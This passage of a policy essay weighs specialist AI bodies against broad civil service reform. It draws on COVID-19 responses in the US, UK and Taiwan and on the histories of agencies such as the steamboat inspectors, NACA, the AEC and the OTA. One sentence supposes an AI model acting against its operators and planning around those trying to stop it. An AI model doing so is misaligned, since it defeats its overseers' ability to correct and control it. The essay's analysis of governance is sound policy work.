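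In *New year, new era of government reform*, Stier (2026) described federal systems under immense strain from years of underinvestment and accumulated mandates, made worse by the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service. Stier writes for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that campaigns for a better civil service, so he has an interest in concluding that reform is needed, but his description fits Pahlka's examples.

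Everybody gains from better government, so a funder who cares mainly about AI might expect somebody else to pay for it. Treasuries do pay for a good deal of it, but private donors have been slower. When Pahlka spoke to ChinaTalk, the Recoding America Fund had raised just under $40m of the $120m it wanted. A funder preparing for AI would also choose different reforms from one who wanted shorter queues. They would probably start with emergency hiring and with contracts that let governments expand their computing power overnight.

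### Which reform, and whose

Reformers give some support to Holden Karnofsky's doubt that anyone can reliably pick the reform that would improve all decisions. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that nobody had been able to say what a good set of unemployment rules would look like, though she said it would certainly take more than 20 pages and a lot fewer than 7,000. *State Capacity Pillar 1*, the civil service programme of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, promises a model law covering pay, hiring, performance and labour relations, but in August 2026 the page still marked it "Coming soon!"

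People also mean different things by civil service reform. On the Statecraft panel, Pahlka and the economist Samuel Hammond agreed that it is too hard for agencies to dismiss poor performers, but they disagreed about Schedule F, a plan to make it easier for a president to remove officials who influence policy. Hammond did not think it was radical and hoped it would bring in new people. Pahlka thought it would not create a real system of accountability and would threaten officials who report unwelcome scientific findings.

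A version of the plan took effect on 9 March 2026, under a final rule that the federal personnel office issued on 6 February. The rule lets agencies dismiss people in such posts at will. In *OPM’s Final “Schedule Policy/Career” Rule is Published*, Bannan (2026), writing for the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, welcomed it as a gain in accountability. A donor who gives money for "civil service reform" without further instructions could therefore help produce the rule that Pahlka opposed.

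The doubt applies much less to small changes. The US Digital Service and the federal personnel office have already tested a hiring process in which experts in a field assess the candidates, and Pahlka reports better hires and more satisfied managers. That process would have got Jack Cable past the first round. She also describes a congressional office that asked her what new orders would force an agency to perform better. She suggested asking what was holding the agency back, and it turned out to have almost no freedom to move money between projects. The office's staff agreed to consider a working capital fund, which would give the agency some of that freedom.

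Reformers have an advantage over the designers of a testing unit because they can work on problems that are already visible, such as a bad hiring rule, while testers have to guess which danger is coming. Removing a bad rule can still take persistence. Pahlka said on the panel that officials at the federal health insurance agency spent four years during Trump's first term deleting requirements to use fax machines. The requirements came back two years later because the team had missed other rules that referred to them.

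### A more capable state

A state that hires well and shares data between departments can also watch its citizens more closely. A government can use general competence for any purpose, so this objection applies more to broad reform than to a team that tests models. Reformers can reduce the danger by spending some of the money on the people who check the government. Watney wants Congress to be able to oversee how the executive branch uses AI, and Pahlka wants civil servants to remain independent enough to speak up. Those protections are harder to add once a government has become powerful and used to working without them.

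### Is willingness what is missing?

Some critics of Vaintrob's essay think she is solving the wrong problem, because governments could already write adequate rules for AI and choose not to. They cite SB 1047, a Californian bill they consider competently drafted. Its cost threshold would soon have been out of date, which makes it an awkward example, but it did fail because the governor vetoed it.

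The case for reform is weaker if governments lack the will to act. Better hiring and contracting do not make a legislature pass a law on AI, and the reforms themselves need willing legislators. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that AI can rewrite a law but cannot get it passed, and that somebody benefits from nearly every bad rule. Departments that come to depend on AI products may also become more reluctant to restrict the companies that sell them.

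Specialist bodies would suffer too, but they have one way to make ministers more willing. A testing institute can show them that a particular model can break into a power grid, and they may then act. If ministers have already seen enough evidence and still do nothing, more testers will not help either. The money would then do the most good if spent on persuading voters and legislators. A foundation may pay for that within the legal limits on lobbying, but a treasury should not fund it.

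But a government's willingness to act can change much faster than its competence. Watney points out that policy often stays the same for years and then changes suddenly. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created NASA, the military research agency DARPA and a large education programme within a year. Likewise, Britain's October 2026 Budget came within weeks of two AI security incidents. A government that is unwilling today may be willing next month, and it will then have to act with the staff, contracts and computer systems it already has.

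A government's competence may also affect whether it is given the power to regulate AI. Voters who have waited months for an unemployment payment have some reason to doubt that the same government could regulate AI, and legislators who expect it to bungle a new power are less likely to grant one. Better services might win back some trust, but a funder who expects dangerous models within a few years could not count on that happening in time.

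## Does general competence help in a new kind of crisis?

In the example of ten possible AI crises, better hiring and contracting did as much good as a testing unit only because they were assumed to cut the damage by 12% every time. At 6%, the testing unit would do twice as much good on average. The percentage represents transfer, which is how much competence built for ordinary tasks helps in a new kind of crisis. The case for broad reform depends on high transfer, because reform pays for ordinary competence. But if transfer is high even for the tasks that matter most, the case for specialist bodies is weak, since a well-run civil service could do most of their work.

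COVID-19 is the best test available because almost every government faced the same new virus within a few months and recorded infections and deaths. Researchers have compared those figures with two kinds of score. Preparedness scores mostly measure specialist preparation, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans. Government effectiveness scores come closer to measuring general competence.

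### The countries that looked ready

The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of Covid-19. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and wider risks such as political instability. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

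By June 2020 both were among the worst-hit countries, as *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* pointed out. Jamaica and Fiji, which ranked among the least prepared, had almost eliminated the virus. Taiwan, one of the best performers at that point, was not in the index at all. The World Health Organization's own assessments did no better. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, both sets of scores correlated only weakly with deaths per million up to July 2020 (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations were positive, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths.

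The result depended on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55. One likely reason is that the virus reached the busy, well-connected countries of western Europe first, while much of eastern Europe escaped until the following winter.

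### What distorts the comparison

Age affected COVID-19 death rates more than anything governments did. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of the question, found that age structure explained 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died. Rich countries tend to have both better preparedness scores and older populations, so comparing death rates without adjusting for age makes preparation look useless or even harmful. Geography also affected infection rates, which rose in winter, and the proportion of people living at low altitude explained about 5% of the variation in them.

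Competent governments also count a larger share of deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) reports a slightly positive link between preparedness and deaths, which became negative after adjustment for under-reporting and age. A government that tested few people and kept poor records could therefore seem to have handled the virus well.

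Researchers partly avoid this problem by using excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. On this measure the United States and Brazil still did badly, but Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India did worse, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*. Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full, which makes the measure a fairer test of how a whole state coped.

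But researchers can calculate excess deaths only for countries with good death records. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) began with 127 countries and could use only 59, most of them fairly rich. Countries with higher scores on the 2021 edition of the index tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. Advanced economies had higher scores and fewer excess deaths, but among countries of similar wealth the score did little to predict which would do better.

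Two parts of the index, early detection and the wider risk environment, did predict lower mortality in 2021. Early detection is specialist work, while the risk environment score covers the general condition of the state, including its infrastructure and political stability, so the finding gives some support to each side. That support is weak because the 2021 edition came out during the pandemic, and its scores may partly reflect how countries had already performed.

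### Trust in the *Lancet* study

Bollyky and colleagues' study in *The Lancet* deals with these problems more thoroughly than the early comparisons do. It covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers treated infections per head and the share of infected people who died as separate outcomes, because stopping a virus from spreading takes different abilities from treating the sick.

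They first estimated how each country would have done with average values for conditions that governments mostly cannot change quickly. These included season, altitude, population density and income for infections, and age, income, body weight, smoking and air pollution for deaths among the infected. They then tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time, for links to the remaining differences between countries.

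None of the preparedness or health-care scores helped explain why some countries did better. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low and still had low adjusted rates of infection and death. General government effectiveness and state fragility had no statistically significant relationship with the outcomes either. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that only specialist preparation works or the claim that competent administration saved lives.

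Trust had the clearest relationship with infection rates. Trust in government accounted for about 7% of the variation in those rates, and trust in other people for about 17%. If these relationships are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 13%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40%. Countries with less corrupt governments also had lower infection rates, and in richer countries both kinds of trust were associated with higher vaccination rates.

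The null result for government effectiveness is weaker evidence against broad administrative reform than it looks, for three reasons. The researchers adjusted for national income before testing government effectiveness, which removes part of its effect if good government helps to make a country rich. Because they tested so many measures, they also set a strict threshold for significance, and a moderate effect could have missed it. And the infection figures are model estimates based on deaths, hospital numbers and blood surveys, and are least reliable where records are poor.

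The result on trust needs the same caution. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so in some countries people may have trusted their government because it was handling the pandemic well. Civil service reform can also do little, at least directly, to raise people's trust in each other. Bollyky and colleagues found that this trust was lowest where inequality and corruption were high, and faster hiring would probably not change either of those.

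### Scores for government effectiveness

The World Bank's government effectiveness score, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5, covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking. Singapore, Switzerland and Denmark had the highest scores in 2019, according to *COVID-19 case doubling time associated with non-pharmaceutical interventions and vaccination*. The score combines the opinions of experts, firms and households, so it measures a government's reputation as much as its performance.

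Two studies found that government effectiveness predicted lower Covid-19 mortality. The earlier one, *Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness*, used the 428,248 deaths recorded by 13 June 2020 and adjusted for the number of elderly people and hospital beds. But it measured deaths per 100 recorded cases, which fall when a country finds more mild cases. A government that tested widely could therefore look better at saving lives than it was.

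*National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries* is better evidence because it uses excess deaths. Countries with higher scores for government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and control of corruption had lower excess mortality and started vaccinating earlier. The study combines the four scores into one, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from an effective civil service and how much from, say, honest courts. Rich countries also bought most of the early vaccines, which would produce the same pattern even if their officials were no better.

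General competence probably helped, but the effect was too small or too closely tied to wealth for these studies to isolate. The studies also compare countries as different as Denmark and Burundi, while a foundation or treasury can only make one government slightly better. For funding decisions, it is more useful to look at what particular governments did and which abilities they had to build from nothing.

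### The first American test

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's specialist agency for infectious disease, traditionally develops the first tests for new diseases. China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and in February the CDC sent test kits to public health laboratories. Within days, some reported that they could not validate the kits. The CDC did not have a working replacement until late February.

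In *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the federal health department, traced the kit's development through three CDC laboratories. One designed the test, another made the chemical ingredients and a third packed the kits. The auditors found that the lead laboratory had few resources and no written procedures for developing a test kit. Nobody had clear responsibility for overseeing the test as the emergency grew. The CDC also had no agency-wide systems for controlling laboratory documents or managing laboratory quality, and its framework for scaling up a response was still a draft.

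The auditors say only that these weaknesses may have contributed to the failure, and note that the CDC still produced a working test within two months of seeing the genome. The agency had built the scientific skill and laboratory network in advance. It relied on another part of government, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for emergency permission to use the test. Many ordinary quality controls did not exist, so the agency was not bypassing them in the rush.

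This specialist body had the expertise but lacked ordinary management. A delay of a few weeks also did more harm because the country had few alternatives. Until 29 February, the FDA expected other laboratories to get emergency authorisation before using their own tests. A government that has one specialist body for a task needs a way to replace it quickly when it gets something wrong.

### Taiwan's command centre

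Taiwan had a severe outbreak of SARS in 2003, caused by a virus related to the one that causes COVID-19. The next year it set up a national health command centre and gave officials legal power to coordinate ministries during an epidemic. On 20 January 2020, the day before Taiwan confirmed its first COVID-19 case, the government activated its epidemic command centre under that system. The centre could direct border checks, quarantine, schools and supplies together, which a health ministry could not normally do.

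Much of what Taiwan used against Covid-19 belonged to ordinary government. Nearly everyone had a national health insurance card. In late January 2020 officials linked the insurance database to immigration records, so that doctors could see whether a patient had recently travelled to an affected area. Pharmacies later used the same cards to ration masks, and soldiers helped to staff the factories that made them. The government also bypassed the normal market for masks by banning exports and taking over distribution. It relaxed the usual separation between health and travel records, and tracked people in quarantine through their phones.

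Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, among more than 23 million people. Its specialist centre would have had much less useful data if the insurance system had been incomplete or its records unreliable. But someone still had to decide in January to connect that system to border data, so the case supports both specialist bodies and broad administrative reform.

Taiwan is also an island that could close its borders, and its people remembered SARS and readily wore masks. Its preparation worked less well later in the pandemic. Vaccines arrived slowly, and hundreds of people died in an outbreak that began in spring 2021. Bollyky and colleagues placed Taiwan among the countries that prevented infections well but had a high death rate among those infected.

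### BARDA and Operation Warp Speed

The United States also had a specialist agency for developing medicines in an emergency. Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 to pay for vaccines and drugs against threats, such as anthrax or pandemic flu, that companies had little commercial reason to prepare for. By 2020 it had years of experience contracting with drug companies, and it agreed to fund Johnson & Johnson's and Moderna's vaccines before the government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May.

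Warp Speed added money, people and political attention. The Defense Department lent contracting officers and logistics planners, and General Gustave Perna ran operations alongside Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK. The government distributed most of the doses by extending the CDC's existing contract with McKesson, which delivered childhood vaccines. Officials used agreements that are exempt from many federal purchasing rules and paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The companies still had to complete large trials. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December.

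BARDA is the strongest case for building a specialist body early. It already had staff, legal powers and working relations with companies when Covid-19 appeared, and it could sign contracts within weeks. But the vaccination programme fell short where it depended on ordinary government. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, and only about 3 million had received a dose by then. State health departments had to organise most of the injections, and Congress did not approve the main funding for that work until the end of the month.

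One of BARDA's preparations also failed. In 2012 the agency had contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In spring 2021 the company had to throw away about 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after workers there contaminated them with ingredients for another vaccine. The government had paid for spare capacity for years without making sure it would work at full scale.

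### Britain's vaccines and its protective equipment

Britain had nothing like BARDA. Catherine Bingham, the venture capitalist who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she had seen no plan for vaccines against an unknown disease (Bingham 2025, *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham*). She said that existing plans relied too much on influenza and that successive governments had failed to build relationships with vaccine companies. As a biotech investor, she had a professional reason to value such relationships, but the government did have to look quickly for outsiders, which supports her view.

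The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, proposed the taskforce on 24 March 2020 in a message to the Prime Minister's chief adviser, writing that "It can't all just sit in DHSC", the health department. Ministers announced it on 17 April and confirmed Bingham as chair on 16 May. She filled the senior posts with drug industry experts and civil servants, and by the end of the year more than 150 people worked for it. The government put together a specialist body in under two months, which counts against the claim that nobody can do so in the middle of a crisis.

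The taskforce could move fast because it drew on existing institutions. Jones (2025), an official in the business department who helped to set up the taskforce, describes the department's support in *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones*. The department provided its human resources, audit, finance and computer systems. A Treasury-owned body that specialises in complex deals lent negotiators, and a senior defence official became director general. Britain also had strong university laboratories and an existing system for running clinical trials.

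The taskforce bypassed fewer normal controls than its reputation suggests. The government raised the department's spending limits so that it could commit smaller sums quickly, and officials sped up reviews. The Prime Minister chose Bingham without an open competition. But investments still needed a full business case, outside experts had to declare their interests, and ministers approved the largest contracts. The normal department and Treasury committees approved £5.23bn for the programme in June and July. In this case, ordinary controls worked quickly because senior people wanted them to.

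In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, counted the vaccine programme among the successes of Britain's response. She cited an estimate that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. The taskforce deserves credit for only some of those lives, because companies would have developed vaccines without it, but it got more of them to Britain sooner.

In the same months, the same government bought protective equipment for hospitals and care homes, with very different results. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) that almost £10bn of the roughly £15bn spent on this equipment was wasted. Buyers could not easily see how much stock existed or how fast hospitals used it. Too few officials knew how to buy health equipment in an emergency, and nobody had tested the plans in a pandemic exercise. Officials also set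 up a "High Priority Lane" for some offers, which tended to favour suppliers with government connections. Boardman also noted in the *Boardman Review of Government COVID 19 Procurement final report* that it was hard to move staff between parts of the civil service and that some teams had very high turnover.

The vaccine taskforce had an easier job than the departments buying protective equipment, so its better results don't by themselves show that specialist teams are better buyers. The taskforce negotiated with a handful of established companies, while equipment buyers faced a worldwide rush for gloves and masks and a flood of offers from firms they did not know. The taskforce also deliberately paid for several vaccines, expecting some to fail, so its spending on the failures was not waste in the usual sense. Even so, better stock records and a trained reserve of buyers would have saved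 a great deal of money, and broad reform is meant to supply both.

Britain did not keep everything it had built. The government announced in June 2022 that the taskforce would close, and moved its functions to permanent bodies. In January 2023 the business secretary chose not to fund further projects with the money left in a programme to expand vaccine manufacturing. Hallett has since asked the government to keep the rapid creation of specialist taskforces in its pandemic plans.

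### Which abilities carried over

The ability to deliver routine services carried over best to the pandemic. By July 2021 almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose of a Covid vaccine, from a health service that already gave millions of people a flu vaccine every winter. British hospitals also enrolled patients in the RECOVERY trial, which showed that dexamethasone, an existing anti-inflammatory drug, saved lives. Hallett put the number saved in the UK by March 2021 at 22,000. Staff were doing a familiar job on a much larger scale. American states had also vaccinated people before, but many had too little money and time to expand.

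Contracting skills helped in a new crisis when governments had skilled buyers and let them work faster. The American programme borrowed military contracting officers, and the British one borrowed Treasury negotiators. Experience of routine purchasing was much less useful to officials who suddenly had to judge thousands of unknown suppliers.

Data helped when officials could use it for purposes nobody had planned. Taiwan used an insurance database for travel warnings and rationing, while British buyers lacked basic information about their own stock. The difference was whether records were complete and departments could share them. This is probably the best argument in the COVID-19 evidence for broad administrative reform, since complete records are useful in almost any crisis.

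Public trust seems to have carried over too, although governments can't buy it the way they buy a database. Hallett found lower vaccine uptake in deprived areas and some ethnic minority communities, and named lack of trust in authority as one significant cause.

Some existing plans, skills and procedures did not transfer well to the pandemic. Plans for influenza were a poor guide to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. General officials could not judge which vaccine technology was likely to work, and Bingham said that the original business department team knew little about the drug industry. Normal approvals also took too long everywhere. Ministers could decide to speed up approvals, but governments had to find people who already had the expertise.

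General competence therefore helped a lot when the crisis demanded more of something the government already did, but little when somebody had to make a new technical judgement. A single figure such as 12% doesn't show this difference. A funder should ask which tasks an AI crisis would involve, and how many of them would be larger versions of ordinary ones.

### From a virus to an AI crisis

The COVID-19 pandemic was less new than it seemed at the time. Bingham counted six earlier outbreaks in this century, from SARS to Zika, and every country already had a health ministry, laboratories and some experience of quarantine. Few governments have an equivalent for AI. Existing institutions would therefore probably cope less well with an AI crisis that had no close precedent than they did with COVID-19.

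Expertise would also be harder to borrow in an AI crisis. Scientists everywhere could study the virus once its genome was public, and Britain could recruit people from drug companies that had not caused the emergency. With AI, a government might depend on the company that made the dangerous model for both expertise and access to the model. Jones warned that a future chief scientific adviser might not have Vallance's background in the relevant science. A government that planned to assemble an AI taskforce only once a crisis began would be relying on similar luck in finding the right people, which strengthens the case for keeping at least a small team in place.

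Governments may also have less time to respond to an AI crisis. The Vaccine Taskforce had weeks to form, whereas the PHP flaws led governments to take websites offline at once. In an emergency that lasts a day, governments have to rely on what they already have, whether that is a specialist team or a competent computer department. An AI crisis that lasted years, such as widespread unemployment, would be more like the pandemic and give governments more time to improvise.

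An AI crisis could be a pandemic, if somebody used a model to help design a pathogen. Governments would then need the same kinds of tests, vaccines and protective equipment as in 2020, and the evidence would apply almost directly. It applies least to a model that acts against its operators, because such a model could plan around the people trying to stop it, whereas a virus only mutates.

Better evidence would come from comparing many similar organisations that faced the same shock with different kinds of preparation. The PHP emergency allows one such comparison. Researchers could measure how long each department took to restore its services, and check whether specialist help or good ordinary management made the bigger difference. They would have to allow for the number of websites each department ran and the age of its software, and departments would have to publish accurate recovery times.

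Governments could also test this with exercises. They could give half of a group of similar departments access to a specialist AI team and spend the same amount on training, records and emergency contracts in the rest. An unannounced drill some months later could measure how quickly each department identified the problem, got a legal decision and restored its service. The drills should include at least one threat that the specialist team had not prepared for, because a drill built around its expertise would overstate its value. With a few dozen departments, the test could detect only a large difference, but it would still give funders more evidence about AI than COVID-19 does.

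## What happened to earlier agencies built for new technologies

COVID-19 tested specialist bodies for two or three years. Older agencies show what happens over decades, when the crisis that created a body is long past and its budget has to compete with other spending. This section compares four American agencies and one British one. Two could only research and advise, while the other three could refuse licences.

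### Steamboat inspectors

Boiler explosions began killing people regularly on American rivers in the 1820s. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths across the country between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July, Congress passed the first federal safety law.

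The law was weak. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine boilers twice a year but had no standard to judge them by. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, which was his only income from the job. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could do little better, because nobody can tell by looking whether a boiler will hold under pressure. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

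Congress tried again in August 1852. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the law passed. That looks high for boilers alone, since Langlois and colleagues count 238 deaths from explosions on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) in all of 1852, though their figure excludes the east coast.

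The new law created the Steamboat Inspection Service, with nine supervising inspectors chosen for their experience of steam navigation and local inspectors under them. Inspectors no longer depended on steamboat owners for their income. They tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes at any time. The U.S. Congress barred officials from giving papers to a passenger steamboat that did not comply, so owners could not ignore the inspectors.

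Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions, deaths and person-miles travelled on the western rivers for every year from 1825 to 1860. A person-mile is one person, passenger or crew, travelling one mile.

| Period | Law in force | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | None for most of the period | 63 | 735 | 24.6 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 law | 151 | 1,557 | 9.2 |
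| 1853–60 | 1852 law | 47 | 578 | 2.8 |

The 1838 law probably had no effect, although both laws look successful in the table. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, and once Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they could not detect any effect of the law. The year 1838 was also unusually bad, with 282 deaths. Legislators tend to act after the worst years, and deaths usually fall the year after a very bad one, whatever legislators do.

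The 1852 law reduced explosions on the western rivers. If they had continued to decline at the earlier rate, there would have been about 131 from 1853 to 1860, nearly three times the actual number. At about 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is roughly a thousand lives. The effect shrank over time: in 1853, boats had 77% fewer explosions per mile than the old trend predicted, but in 1860 they had only 42% fewer.

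Some of the credit belongs to better equipment. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell and the exposed metal weakened. Just before 1852, owners widely adopted a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept working when the boat stopped. Langlois and colleagues think that the government may have saved more lives through research than through regulation.

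That research began in 1830, when the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boiler explosions. Its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and caught fire. The institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and boat crews went on believing the old theories. Most of the people who needed the findings could not read them until more than a decade later, in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report of 10,000 copies.

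The inspectors also relied on other officials. In 1853 they had trouble because government officers had not supplied proper instruments, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*. The Treasury introduced a patented safety guard that apparently worked poorly, an episode that Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, treats as a failure of scientific technology. Scientific American had said that everything depended on the inspectors' ability and honesty, and its *Steamboat Accidents* reported many accidents since the law took effect.

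Federal steamboat inspectors were still missing serious hazards in 1904. That June, the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York and about a thousand people died, many of them because the life jackets and fire hoses were rotten. An inspector had passed the ship the month before. The government merged the Steamboat Inspection Service with another shipping bureau in 1932, and the Coast Guard took over its work during the Second World War.

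### The aeronautics committee

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) had no authority over anyone. Congress created it in March 1915, when European governments had built aeronautical laboratories and the United States had almost none. Its members were unpaid, and its first budget was $5,000. Its budget was $200,000 in 1921, $38.4m in 1944 and $117.3m in 1958 (NASA, 2023). NACA had fewer than 500 staff until the Second World War and about 8,000 when NASA replaced it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *The Birth of NASA*.

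NACA mostly trained its own experts. It hired young engineers straight from university and valued loyalty and teamwork above brilliance (Roland 1985, *Model Research*). It also built wind tunnels that few others could match. Its engineers published more than 16,000 reports, including designs for wing shapes and the NACA cowling, an engine cover that reduced drag. Manufacturers and the armed forces used the results because they made aircraft better.

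Industry gradually gained influence over NACA's work. NACA at first kept company representatives off its committees so that they could not steer research in their own interest. They later joined the subcommittees, then the technical committees and finally the main committee. Roland argues that NACA increasingly answered the daily requests of manufacturers and the military instead of forming its own view of where aviation was going. It missed jet propulsion, which the Germans and British developed first, and it came late to helicopters.

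He also blames NACA's weak political position. The agency constantly had to defend its budget, and one bold mistake could have ended it, so its leaders avoided bold projects. They also had to keep customers happy, which made it hard for anyone to criticise the agency honestly. The military and the manufacturers praised it in public partly because they wanted it to keep working for them.

Roland admits that he noticed NACA's failings more than its virtues, and that the evidence is not enough to separate its contribution from those of universities, manufacturers and the armed forces. But he wrote his history for NASA, which had good reason to prefer a kinder account.

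Congress replaced NACA with NASA in 1958, in reaction to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. NACA's director, Hugh Dryden, had told Congress that a plan to shoot a man straight up and bring him down by parachute was a stunt, like firing a woman out of a cannon. He was right about the science, but legislators wanted someone more enthusiastic, so they put NACA's laboratories and staff into NASA under a different head. One reason for the change was that NACA had largely done its job, since the United States now had a strong aircraft industry that paid for much of its own research.

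### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the atomic bombs of 1945, Congress wanted civilians in charge of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member commission, which took over the laboratories, factories and scientists of the wartime bomb project. Few new agencies have started with so much expertise. By the 1960s the commission was spending more than $2bn a year and had about 7,000 staff, and its contractors employed many times that number.

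A second act, in 1954, allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations. It made the commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety, according to the *History* page of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies that replaced it. The commission had to protect the public without "restrictive or inflexible" regulations that would slow the industry's growth (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997, *Controlling the Atom*).

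Combining the two jobs made sense at first, because almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the commission or its contractors, and a separate regulator would have had to hire from the same small group. But the commission soon had to choose between its two duties. In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers said they did not know enough to be sure it would be safe there. The commission approved construction anyway and at first refused to publish their advice. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation outside the plant.

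The commission moved its regulatory staff into a separate branch in 1961, but both branches still answered to the same five commissioners. The conflict became public in the early 1970s over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if the normal supply fails. Small-scale tests in Idaho had gone badly. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted its safety rules, and some said managers had discouraged them from raising the problem.

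President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and a new energy research agency took over promotion, and both opened on 19 January 1975, according to an official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025).

The split did not immediately change how the regulators worked. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Many of its staff had come from the old agency. More recently, critics have complained that the NRC is too cautious. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to speed up licensing. Even after the split, politicians could push the regulator in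 either direction.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the late 1960s Congress had to vote on missile defence and a supersonic airliner, and most of the experts available to it worked for the president. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it independent advice. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the office and chose its studies.

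At its largest the OTA had about 200 staff, and near the end it cost about $22m a year. It kept a small permanent core and hired outside specialists as needed. For each study it set up a panel that might include company engineers, academics and campaigners, so no single industry had much chance to capture the OTA. It published about 750 reports in all.

Congress acted on some of the reports by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1983 the OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and a 1988 law banned most private employers from doing so. The OTA's supporters claimed that its study of the Social Security Administration's plans for new computers had saved the government $368m. That would have paid for the OTA for more than 16 years, although supporters often overestimate an agency's savings.

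Some conservatives decided that the Office of Technology Assessment was biased after a 1984 paper and a longer 1988 report cast doubt on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Others found the office slow, because a full study could take two years and Congress often had to vote sooner.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut the legislature's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy target because it had no legal duties that another body would have to take over, and the public hardly knew it existed. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had run a glass company, tried to save it and failed. The office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

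The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and has more than 3,000 staff, later took on some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress asked it to try technology assessment, and in 2002 it published a pilot study on identifying travellers by their fingerprints, faces or eyes. In 2019 the GAO moved this work into a new science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people. The team has studied subjects including AI in medicine and the environmental effects of generative AI. Also in 2019, the House voted to fund a revived OTA, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

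The technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer from abolition than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was, because Congress needs the GAO for ordinary audits. The team also has a legal right to see federal agencies' records. But auditors are used to checking what the government has already done, and a legislature deciding about a new technology needs help with what might happen next. Like the OTA, the GAO usually offers policy options in its technology assessments, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone followed them. Congress had no such service from 1995 to 2002, when it was dealing with the commercial internet and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

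### Britain's fertility regulator

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. The government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry, and in 1984 her committee recommended a regulator. Legislation took another six years. Meanwhile, doctors and medical researchers set up a voluntary licensing body, which had no legal power but gave clinics some practice at being inspected.

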